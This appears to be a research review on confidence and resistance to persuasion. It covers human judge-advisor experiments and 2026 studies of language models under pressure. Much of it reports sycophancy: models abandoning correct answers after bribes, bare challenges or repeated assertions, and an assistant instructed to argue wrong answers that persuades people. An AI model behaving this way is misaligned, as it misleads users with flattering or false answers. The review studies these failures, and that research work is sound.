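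Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people typically give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's, which they called egocentric discounting. When two people are equally well informed and make independent errors, averaging their estimates works best, so most people would do better to move further toward the advice. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. In later work by Yaniv, people who knew more about the subject discounted advice more, which is sensible if the adviser knows less than they do.

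Moussaïd and colleagues (2013) showed participants another person's answer to a factual question, along with that person's confidence in it. Participants tended to keep their own estimate when they were more confident than the other person, and were more likely to compromise or adopt the other estimate when they were less confident. Resistance can therefore depend on the other person's confidence as well as one's own.

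The weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice deserved it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how people in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments could have judged an adviser without learning the right answers. An adviser who dates the constitution to 1450 probably knows little history, and one who gives a range of nine centuries admits to knowing little. A participant with partial knowledge can also recognise that a guess is close. All these clues depend on numerical answers, so a choice between two options offers fewer of them.

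### Why people correct confident errors

In a 2001 study by Butterfield and Metcalfe, participants answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence and saw the right answer when they were wrong. On a later retest, they were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been most confident about, a result known as the *hypercorrection effect*. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected the opposite: someone who was sure that Toronto is the capital of Canada, for example, would be harder to correct than someone who was guessing.

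*The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) repeated the finding in two experiments with Columbia students. In one, the students corrected 73% of low-confidence errors, 76% of medium-confidence errors and 82% of high-confidence errors. In the other, the figures were 67%, 71% and 77%. The rank correlations between confidence and correction were only 0.13 and 0.16, so confidence only weakly predicts whether someone will correct a particular error.

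Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. The students also had to press a key whenever they heard a faint tone, which sometimes sounded while the right answer was on the screen. They missed more tones when the right answer contradicted one they had been sure of, and they were more likely to remember a right answer if they had missed the tone that accompanied it. Familiarity also contributes, because people tend to make confident errors on subjects they know something about, where the right answer is easier to learn.

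Hypercorrection is compatible with the idea that confidence protects an answer against mere disagreement. The students saw the correct answer from a computer that had the answer key, and by Bayes' rule such a source should overturn almost any belief. If it is right 99.9% of the time, its answer shifts the log-odds by about 6.9, more than enough to reverse a confidence of 99%. A stranger who says "I think it's Ottawa" provides much weaker evidence, which a confident person could reasonably ignore. The retest also measured whether the students remembered the correction, and surprise helps memory.

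Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, found that people who failed to correct an error a week later were more likely to repeat it if they had originally been confident in it. People can therefore accept an authoritative correction to a confident belief at once, then return to that belief when they forget the correction.

Metcalfe and Eich, in *Memory and truth*, tested what happens when the "correction" is false. In five experiments from 2019, students answered general knowledge questions and then saw a word to memorise, which could be the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Later they had to recall the word and then give the answer they believed was true.

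Students' confidence in their answers went with acceptance of true corrections and resistance to false ones. Students who had been wrong remembered the right answer better if they had been more confident, as usual. Among students who had been right, greater confidence did not go with better memory for false feedback. In four of the five experiments, these students were also significantly more likely to return to their right answer at the end if they had been more confident in it. In the fifth, they returned to it 99% of the time, so there was almost no variation for confidence to explain.

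False feedback still led students to give up some right answers. When nobody told them whether the feedback was true, they gave only 60%, 69% and 87% of their originally right answers at the end of the three experiments. Students who had been confidently wrong were also better at remembering a second wrong answer, which suggests they had little to check it against.

Metcalfe and Eich illustrate this with the question of which US state east of the Mississippi is the largest. Someone who knows the answer is Georgia will reject Texas because it lies west of the river. Someone who answered Minnesota may not know where the river runs, and may accept Texas because it is so large. Both might have reported the same confidence before seeing the feedback. Knowledge that bears on the new answer protects the first person, and a confidence rating measures this knowledge only roughly.

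### Arguing with an AI assistant that is wrong

In November 2026 Jones and colleagues published four experiments in which people discussed factual questions with an AI assistant instructed to defend a particular answer, right or wrong. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100. They then discussed five of them with the assistant for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

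The assistant always disagreed with the participant on the last of the five questions. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind in the first three experiments, depending on whether it had been right or wrong in the four earlier conversations.

| Experiment | Average starting confidence | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded, assistant right so far | Persuaded, assistant wrong so far |
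|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95 | No | 38% | 48% |

In the third experiment, all the participants had answered the last question correctly and with high confidence, yet the assistant persuaded 42% of them to abandon their answer. A bare message from the assistant naming the wrong answer succeeded only 17% of the time, so the argument added substantially to the effect. Participants who never learned the right answers followed a consistently wrong assistant about as readily as a consistently right one. Participants' own ratings suggest that few of them were just being polite. In the first experiment, average confidence in the answer rose from 21 before the last conversation to 76 after it.

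Higher initial confidence predicted more resistance in all four experiments. Each additional 10 points of confidence was associated with about 11% lower odds of being persuaded in the first experiment and 21 to 24% lower odds in the others. But this protection depended on whether the participant was right. In an analysis of 677 disagreements with the assistant, the predicted chance of persuading a participant with the right answer was 82% at a confidence of 50 and 60% at a confidence of 90. For a participant with the wrong answer, the chances were 83% and 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

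This pattern matches Metcalfe and Eich's, although it comes from an exploratory analysis. Confident people who are right often know something that exposes a flaw in a false argument, while those who are wrong know less that counts against a true one. When the assistant named an answer without arguing for it, true answers had no advantage over false ones. In Metcalfe and Eich's experiments, a single false word was enough to show a difference, perhaps because it was new to the students and they could test it against what they knew. Participants choosing between two options had already considered and rejected the one the assistant named.

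The assistant also sometimes abandoned a false position, especially when participants disagreed with it. When it did, it persuaded them only 8% of the time. If confident, well-informed people made the assistant concede more often, that could explain part of their resistance. However, when Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations in which it conceded, the difference between right and wrong participants became somewhat larger.

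Persuasion rates were high partly because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, which the researchers chose because people often get them wrong. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they rated at 90 or more for confidence. An answer with a 55% chance of being right has log-odds of only 0.2, so a fairly weak argument should be enough to overturn it. The participants also had no money at stake, and most were undergraduates, so they may have defended their answers less vigorously than people would outside a laboratory.

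Need for cognition also predicted resistance in the first three experiments. After adjustment for initial confidence, each additional standard deviation on this trait went with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the assistant's success rate. This agrees with Haugtvedt and Petty's results on attitudes and has the same weakness, because participants were not assigned to think harder. Jones and colleagues examined ten traits in all. After they corrected for this, the link between need for cognition and the success rate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054), but the link with changes in confidence remained significant (p = .009).

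Self-rated expertise gave no such protection. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and more accurate on questions in those fields, but they were no harder to persuade, and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so real experts might do better. Still, modest knowledge of a field evidently doesn't guarantee that a person can find the flaw in a fluent argument, and people less inclined to think the argument through may not look for one.

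## Token probability as a predictor in open-weight models

People can only report how sure they are, but researchers can read answer probabilities directly from an *open-weight* model, one whose trained network anyone can download and run. They can then measure an answer's margin before a challenge and how far the challenge shifts it. Three studies from 2026 did this, and together they suggest that confidence predicts answer changes well when a wrong claim appears beside the question, but much less well when the claim contradicts an answer the model has already given.

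### Flip rates by type of pressure

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open-weight models from six families, ranging in size from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each question offered the right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and a sentence in the prompt favoured the wrong one. The table covers only questions on which the model gave the right answer the higher probability without this sentence.

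| Pressure towards the wrong answer | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses it | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user believes it, from least to most sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user offers a bribe for it | 33% |
| Controls that endorse no answer | under 1% |

Some of this order makes sense. An expert is more likely than a stranger to know the answer, and a user who is very sure is probably right more often than one who is guessing. But a bribe is no evidence about the answer, so it should have changed none of the answers, and it flipped a third of them. The majority also had less influence than one random person, although in Asch's experiments three opponents had far more than one.

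The order was similar across most models, and a typical model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with the overall ranking. The order may depend on the wording of the prompts, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave way more readily to three agreeing agents than to one authoritative user.

### What post-training changes

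De Marez and colleagues also compared 23 base models with post-trained models of the same family and size, using the same questions, wrong answers and pressure for both. Post-training raised the margin by a median of 10.75 logits. This multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by about 47,000, yet the flip rate fell only from 23.3% to 16.3%.

Part of the reason is that pushes also grew, by a median of 2.67 logits. A larger typical margin also does little to protect the answers closest to flipping. When the user offered a bribe, post-training prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones, so the flip rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points, even though the median margin had risen by the same 10.75 logits. The flip rate fell by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief, and by 6.3 points when the claim came from an expert, a majority or a random person.

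The larger pushes after post-training may reflect only a change of scale, not that models have become easier to influence. If post-training only multiplied all of a model's logits by four, every push would be four times as large, but the same answers would flip.

To allow for this, De Marez and colleagues divided each push by the standard deviation of that model's margins before any pressure:

$$\text{scaled push}=\frac{\text{margin before}-\text{margin after}}{\text{standard deviation of the model's margins before}}$$

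For example, suppose a base model's margins have a standard deviation of 3 logits and a claim pushes its answer by 1.5 logits. Suppose also that the post-trained version's margins have a standard deviation of 12 logits and the same claim pushes its answer by 4.2 logits. The raw push has grown by 2.7 logits, but the scaled push, which is the raw push divided by the standard deviation, has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35.

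The real figures were similar. Margins were 3.9 times as spread out after post-training, and the scaled push was 0.15 standard deviations smaller. The 95% interval ran from 0.19 larger to 0.49 smaller, so the data are compatible with a modest change in either direction. On the same scale, the margin grew by 1.10 standard deviations. The fall in flips therefore seems to come from larger margins rather than weaker reactions to pressure.

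This conclusion depends on the spread of margins being a fair unit of comparison. If post-training mainly widened the margins of easy questions, the standard deviation would rise and the scaled push would shrink, even if claims had more influence on the hard questions. Scaling is useful for comparing how suggestible two models are, but whether a particular answer flips depends on its own margin and the push on it, both measured in the same units.

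The comparison also uses only 87 different questions, which the researchers combined with many wrong answers, models and kinds of pressure. The fall of seven percentage points holds up when they account for the choice of questions, but not when they account for the choice of models, because post-training made some small models more likely to change their answers under pressure.

### Larger models

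De Marez and colleagues compared models by their worst flip rate, which is the rate under whichever kind of pressure worked best against each model. By this measure, post-training made the model more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among models below 7 billion parameters, the worst flip rate typically rose by 42 percentage points where post-training hurt and fell by 9 where it helped.

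Flip rates fell clearly with size among post-trained models but hardly changed among base models, because margins and pushes both changed differently with size in the two groups. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, margins grew by a median of 7.68 logits among post-trained models and 2.88 among base models. Larger post-trained models also received smaller pushes, while larger base models received slightly bigger ones.

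Yao and colleagues found less benefit from size. They measured Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 7 to 72 billion. The base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 logits at every size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a smaller lead than the 8-billion-parameter post-trained one. Pushes did not shrink with size either. A user's plain claim moved Llama by 2 to 4 logits at both sizes, and the largest pushes among the post-trained Qwen models occurred at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

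The two studies covered different ranges of model size, which may explain much of the difference between their results. De Marez and colleagues included models with well under a billion parameters, and much of the gain in margin could come from the increase from that size to a few billion. They also used questions with two options, while the other study used four. Post-training increased margins in both studies. Neither study supports a general rule that bigger models are more resistant to pressure.

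### Claims beside the question

Yao and colleagues tested which of a model's answers will flip, which a comparison between models can't show. They used 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and added a sentence endorsing it, such as "I think the answer is B", before the question. They took the questions that the model answered correctly without this sentence, sorted them by the right answer's margin over that wrong option, and divided them into five equal groups.

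Confidence protects an answer only if the push from the user's claim grows more slowly than the margin, which it did. Within each model, the average push differed between the groups by a factor of two or three at most, while the margin grew several-fold. For example, a claim might reduce a margin of 2 logits by 3 and a margin of 12 logits by 5, which would flip only the first answer. Post-trained models followed the user's claim on 12 to 52% of the questions overall, but on only a few per cent in the group with the largest margins.

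The true push may vary even less than these figures suggest, because Yao and colleagues used the same measurement of the margin to sort the answers and to calculate the push.

They also found, as De Marez and colleagues did, that margins account for most of the difference between base and post-trained models. Post-training multiplied the margin of a model's top answer by 2 to 20, depending on the family and the questions, so post-trained models flipped less often than their base versions even though the pushes were no smaller. Accuracy rose by up to 17 percentage points on one set of questions but changed by only a few points on the other three.

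The control sentence, which only mentions an option, produced between half and all of the push that a professor's endorsement did, so much of the push had little to do with who made the claim. When a study reports a flip rate without such a control, some of the apparent deference to a user may just be the effect of seeing a letter in the prompt.

### Objections after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues also let the model answer first and then replied. One reply was a bare challenge: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The post-trained models dropped more than half of their right answers in the group with the smallest margins. A larger margin still helped, but it no longer protected answers reliably. In the group with the largest margins, the post-trained models dropped between 6% and 52% of their right answers, depending on the model, while base models nearly always kept theirs.

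The other reply was "I think the answer is B", which the researchers had earlier placed before the question. When it came as a reply, post-trained models changed between 61 and 100% of their right answers. The table shows the results for the fifth of answers with the largest margins.

| Model | Flips among the firmest fifth of right answers |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, all three post-trained stages | All |
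| Llama-3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct | Nearly all |
| Tülu-3, three post-trained stages | A third to three quarters |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | About a quarter |
| Llama-3.1 base | About half |
| Mistral base | None |

Of the post-trained models, usually labeled "Instruct", margin still made a large difference only in Qwen2.5 Instruct. It gave up nearly all of its answers with the smallest margins but only about a quarter of those with the largest.

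Yao and colleagues call the behaviour of OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct compliance, because these models changed high-margin answers about as often as low-margin ones. But nearly every answer flipped, which makes the evidence less clear. If an objection reduces every margin by 20 logits and no margin is larger than 15, all the answers will flip, even though larger margins still take a stronger objection to overcome. A weaker objection might flip only the low-margin answers. Llama-3.1 base is better evidence that margin can stop mattering, because it flipped about half of its answers in every margin group.

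Even so, such large pushes would be hard to justify. A user who names B after reading the answer A has apparently considered A and rejected it, so the claim deserves more weight than if the user had made it before the model answered. But a push of 10 logits is justified only if the user would be about 22,000 times as likely to say this when B is correct as when A is. Few people are that reliable, and "I think" doesn't suggest that this user is.

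The workings of the models partly explain why the two replies have different effects. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied *attention heads*, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. They ran a model on the same question with and without the user's opinion. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second and checked whether the model returned to the right answer. In Llama-3.1 Instruct, a small set of heads carried the answer the user had named to the point where the model was about to reply. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model agreed with wrong opinions much less often and lost little accuracy on ordinary questions.

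Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named an answer beside the question or after the model's reply. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten. Several of the heads specific to this challenge carried the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. A bare challenge seems to weaken the old answer, while a named alternative adds support for a new one. The overlap of eight heads suggests that a named alternative works in much the same way before and after the model has answered, but more strongly afterwards.

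*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports a similar separation in the behaviour of eleven frontier models. The models' rankings under an opposing opinion and under a bare challenge were almost unrelated.

### Repeated assertions of a wrong answer

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked whether models need to believe that other people disagree with them before they change an answer. They tested six post-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After a model answered, they showed it six lines of text and asked the question again. In the main condition, each line read "The answer is X" without naming a source, where X was the model's second choice, or its first choice among the wrong options.

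| Text between the first and second answer | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| An option that did not exist, six times | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The right answer, six times | 25.7% |
| The wrong answer, from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, six times, with no source | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

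Most of the effect remained when the claim was attributed to no one, and attributing it to six numbered people reduced the effect. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the inserted text as evidence, whoever it comes from. Inserting six assertions of the right answer also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers.

In one control, repeating the right answer to a model that had just given it made the model abandon that answer in about a quarter of cases, more than twice as often as asking it to double-check. Some models may treat any inserted text as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Whatever the reason, some of the flips in these experiments were probably not responses to the content of the claim, and confidence in the answer may not predict them well.

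Initial confidence predicted flips weakly. The flip rate rose from 66.5% to 77.3% when Hu and Qu looked only at right answers with a probability below 0.9, but between 52 and 70% of answers still flipped when the model had started above 0.99. Across the 42 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was 0.62, and the values ranged from below 0.5 to about 0.9. Some of this variation may be noise. Qwen2.5-7B lost 91.8% of its right answers, which left few kept answers to compare with the lost ones.

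The models also gave their new answers high probabilities. When a right answer flipped to a wrong one, the right answer had started with an average probability of 0.90, and the wrong answer that replaced it averaged 0.92. The wrong answer's probability was above 0.9 in 77.1% of cases. A monitor that flagged low-probability answers after the exchange would therefore miss most of these errors. Hu and Qu report that recalibrating the final probabilities with a single scaling factor never restored the original answer. It couldn't have, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

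### Why the results differ

The timing of the claim probably explains most of the gap between the studies. In Yao and colleagues' first experiment, where margin predicted flips well, the claim came before the model had answered. Hu and Qu showed the model its own answer and then contradicted it, as Yao and colleagues also did in conversation, and many firmly held answers flipped in both cases.

Surprisingly, models are easier to sway after they have answered, whereas people in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment became harder to influence once they had written their answers down. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The model's earlier answer should therefore increase its margin. If so, the user's reply must also overcome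 this increase. Yao and colleagues grouped answers by the margin before the model replied, so their groups do not reflect any such increase.

Hu and Qu's prompt also asserts the wrong answer six times, which looks like stronger pressure, but the repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. In a separate test with two of the models and two sets of questions, a single unattributed line flipped 91.6% of right answers, while six flipped 74.7%. Yao and colleagues' single sentence also overturned most answers in conversation.

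Confidence predicts flips less well when pushes vary in strength from one answer to another, but a uniformly stronger push would not have this effect. If a claim pushed all answers equally hard, every answer that flipped would have had a smaller margin than every answer that held, and the AUROC would be 1 however strong the push was. Suppose margins run from 2 to 12 logits. If all pushes are between 3 and 4 logits, margin predicts the flips almost perfectly. If they range from 0 to 20, an answer with a margin of 12 may flip while one with a margin of 2 holds.

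Stronger pressure may well come with more variation of this kind. In Hu and Qu's study, an answer that fell from 99% to 8% while a single rival answer gained the rest of the probability would have lost 7 in log-odds. In Llama-3.1, the loss was 2 to 4 logits when a user's claim appeared beside the question. Some answers in Hu and Qu's study evidently lost as much as 7, while others hardly moved. To predict which answers flip under this kind of pressure, a researcher would need to know both how firm the answer was and what makes the push large.

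The studies also measured confidence differently. Hu and Qu used the probability of the model's first answer, while Yao and colleagues used that answer's lead over the option the user would name. Only the lead reflects how plausible the model finds the user's option, so only the lead can predict that the model will switch to a plausible alternative under pressure but not to an absurd one.

Yao and colleagues' random choice of rival may also have made margin look more useful. It mixed serious rivals with absurd ones, so margins varied widely even between questions on which the model was equally confident. Hu and Qu always pushed the strongest wrong option, which removes much of that variation. The choice of rival had less effect on the flip rate, which fell only from 66.5% to 60.7% when Hu and Qu used a random wrong option instead. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026)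 tested open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and also found that more plausible suggestions led to more yielding.

Post-trained models also give many of their answers probabilities close to 1, which makes it hard to tell which of those answers would withstand more pressure. For the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested, the median probability of the most probable answer was between 0.89 and 1.0. A rule such as "trust any answer above 90%" treats margins of 7 and 14 as the same, although a push of 8 would flip only the answer with the margin of 7.

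Log-odds spread out probabilities that are close to 1. With two options, however, they leave the answers in the same order, and the AUROC depends only on that order, so switching to log-odds would not improve a low AUROC unless rounding had created ties. With more than two options, the margin over a named rival can put the answers in a different order, so it might be a better predictor than the probability of the favourite answer. Hu and Qu do not report that comparison.

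Even after allowing for these differences, the relation between confidence and resistance varies between models. Zhang and Chen subtracted the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one and compared this gap with compliance in three models. In InternLM3-8B, compliance fell to almost zero once the gap exceeded 0.6. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell gradually and was still about 20% at a gap of 0.8 when a single user applied the pressure. Qwen2.5-7B still complied more than 60% of the time at a gap near 1 when a group applied strong pressure.

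Qwen2.5-7B is also the model whose response to a user depended on its margin in Yao and colleagues' conversations, and that flipped most often in Hu and Qu's main condition. Its resistance to a user who says "I think" evidently doesn't carry over to a group or to unattributed text. A score for how well confidence protects a model therefore applies to one kind of pressure and may be misleading about others.

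Confidence was a better predictor under a bare challenge in *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026). Lee asked four open models a question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write a response before reading their final answer. The probability of a model's first answer predicted which correct answers it would abandon, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80.

A bare challenge doesn't include an alternative answer, so the model has to find one itself. That should be harder when one answer holds nearly all the probability, which may be why confidence predicts resistance better here. Even so, two of the models abandoned 11.3% and 12.8% of the correct answers they had given with at least 90% confidence.

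Lee also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity just before the first answer. Combining it with confidence raised the AUROC for predicting flips by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four tests. The internal activity before the challenge therefore contains some information about which answers will flip that the answer's probability does not capture.

### Limits of reading one token

All three main studies read the model's answer from the probabilities of a single token, usually an option letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token often misrepresents the answer a post-trained model then writes, and that it is more sensitive to prompt format than the written answer is. A model might give "A" the highest probability of the option letters, but begin its reply with "Sure" and then argue for C. Yao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking for a single letter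 and checking that the model's written answer matched. But their check doesn't show whether the model would reach the same answer if it wrote a longer reply.

In Lee's experiments, OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer after a bare challenge when Lee started its second reply with "The answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter. When it could write a full reply first, it lost 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones. Yao and colleagues, however, found that the same model gave up answers after a bare challenge even without any reasoning. The difference between the two studies may come from Lee's opening words, since a model that has just written "The answer is (C" may simply repeat the phrase.

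Longer replies can also change whether a challenge seems harmful. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B lost 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it lost 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. About a third of its first answers had been wrong, so the corrections outweighed the losses and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A reading taken immediately after the challenge would have missed most of these corrections.

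Margins also depend on the prompt's format. Yao and colleagues gave models the same questions as plain text and as a chat between a user and an assistant. Mistral Instruct's top answer typically led by 5 to 8 logits in plain text and by 14 to 16 in the chat format. A researcher who measures margins in one format and applies pressure in the other could badly misjudge how much pressure an answer can withstand.

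It is also uncertain how far the results extend beyond multiple choice. When Hu and Qu repeated their test on two models with the options hidden, unattributed assertions made the models lose 75.4% of their right answers. But a plain request to answer again made them lose about 49%, so the assertions added only about 26 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found more overlap between formats in Llama-3.1, where eight of the ten most important attention heads for a named opinion were the same for multiple-choice and free-form questions.

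Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues found that a claim placed beside the question still pushes models substantially at sizes up to 72 billion, but their reported results for conversations come from models with 7 or 8 billion. These experiments therefore do not show whether larger models also abandon their firmest answers when a user contradicts them.

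## Models given advice of stated accuracy

It is hard to say how much a user's "I think the answer is B" should sway a model, because nobody knows how often such users are right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London avoided this problem by telling the model how accurate its adviser was. Of the experiments on language models, theirs is the closest to the judge-advisor experiments on people. Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, but they also tested a larger Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The figures come from the July 2025 preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026.

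### Two questions and an imaginary adviser

Each trial began with a question about the latitude of a city, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Gemma chose correctly about three quarters of the time. A second prompt then described another language model, trained on the same data, whose stated accuracy on such questions ranged from 50% to 100%. This adviser opposed Gemma's first answer, agreed with it, or gave no answer (the prompt showed "xx"). Gemma then gave a final answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy.

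The second prompt also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Replacing the answer hides it from a model, which, unlike a person, has no memory beyond the text it is given. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of advice, stated accuracy and visibility.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the scores (logits) of the two option letters. Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme to use as a starting point for Bayes' rule, so they applied *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by the same number before the softmax. They chose 3.3, the number that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. With this scaling, a lead of 4 logits gives a confidence of 77% instead of 98%, and a lead of 8 gives 92% instead of 99.97%. The expected calibration error after scaling was 0.09.

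Using scores in this way assumes that they reflect evidence rather than just a preference for one answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* with pictures, for example by asking models which of two patches had more contrast. If scores track evidence, the chosen answer's lead over the other should grow as questions get easier when the model is right, but shrink when it is wrong, because mistakes on easy questions should be narrow. The scores followed this pattern in simple visual tasks and a memory task, but not fully in complex visual reasoning. They are therefore a reasonable starting point for simple two-option questions, but a less certain one for harder problems.

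### Sticking to a visible answer

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Psychologists call the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it *choice-supportive bias*. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, by Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, studies this bias in language models that evaluate options for people.

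The averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and the adviser gave no answer. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and there was no opposing advice. Opposing advice therefore added about 73 percentage points to the rate of change when the first answer was hidden, and 39 when it was visible.

Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, after the researchers adjusted for the advice. This increase has no rational basis, since Gemma had produced the answer from the same question and rereading it added no information. For a model such as o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, a visible answer could be evidence, because it summarises reasoning that may no longer be in the model's context. Kumaran (2026) makes a related argument in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment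 More Than Correctness*.

Kumaran and colleagues kept the advice and its timing the same and changed only whether the model could see its earlier answer, so their comparison isolates the effect of seeing it. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, models gave way more readily after they had answered than before. This seems to contradict the protective effect, but the user in those experiments was rejecting the model's answer, while Gemma's adviser had only answered the same question.

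Gemma might have repeated the visible answer without reconsidering the question. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these false answers but only 8.8% of its real ones, so it was not simply copying. However, the question was so easy that Gemma could have corrected the false answers despite a strong tendency to copy. That tendency might still determine a model's answer when it is unsure about a latitude.

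Another possible explanation for the bias is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence appeared there as well as the answer. The bias remained. The answer changed in 33.2% of trials when it was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

### Whose answer it is

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. A rational answerer should instead be swayed by seeing the other model's answer and not by seeing its own. Its own earlier answer adds no new information, but agreement from a second model is some evidence that the answer is right.

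Two newer studies also find that text influences a model more when it is attributed to that model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) inserted opinions on moral dilemmas into prompts and found that models adopted them far more often when they were presented as the model's own past judgment. The word "your" accounted for the effect, which was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models counterarguments to their answers. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when told they had written the counterargument in an earlier session than when the same argument was anonymous.

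Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found that ownership mattered little for a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Ni replayed the model's first answer together with its reasoning, then added a note endorsing a wrong option. The replay helped the model keep right answers whether the prompt presented it as the model's own work or as another participant's. The result may differ from Gemma's because the replay included reasoning, which can support an answer whoever wrote it. Gemma's prompt showed only the answer's letter, so it gave little basis for judging the answer except who wrote it.

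The replay also made wrong answers harder to correct. A note naming the right option corrected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers without the replay and 23% with it. Kumaran and colleagues do not separate right first answers from wrong ones in their main rates, so the fall from 85.0% to 39.2% is not necessarily an improvement. Ni also cites earlier work with Zou in which hiding an agent's own answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority, so the effect of seeing its own answer is not limited to cases with a single adviser.

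### Gemma and Bayes' rule

Suppose the model's confidence in its first answer is *c*, and an adviser with accuracy *r* gives the other answer. If the first answer is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − *r*. If it is wrong, the adviser is right, which happens with probability *r*. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first answer right}\mid\text{opposed})}{P(\text{first answer wrong}\mid\text{opposed})}=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}-\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

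The result is negative when *c* is less than *r*, so a rational answerer choosing between two options switches only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. If it is 80% confident and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues plotted how often Gemma switched answers at each level of confidence when its first answer was hidden, using 10,000 questions for each stated accuracy of the advice. The table shows the confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to switch or stay, alongside the rational switching point. Pushes are in log-odds. The last column gives the push that would make Gemma's switching point rational.

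| Stated accuracy | Rational switching point | Gemma's even-odds point | Deserved push | Push implied by Gemma's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Gemma responded to a 60% accurate adviser as a rational answerer would respond to a 92% accurate one. The first row is the clearest evidence of a mistake. On two-option questions, advice that is right half the time carries no information, and the prompt stated that 50% was chance. Such advice should leave any level of confidence unchanged, so switching from an answer held with 0.7 confidence is a mistake even if that confidence is imperfectly calibrated.

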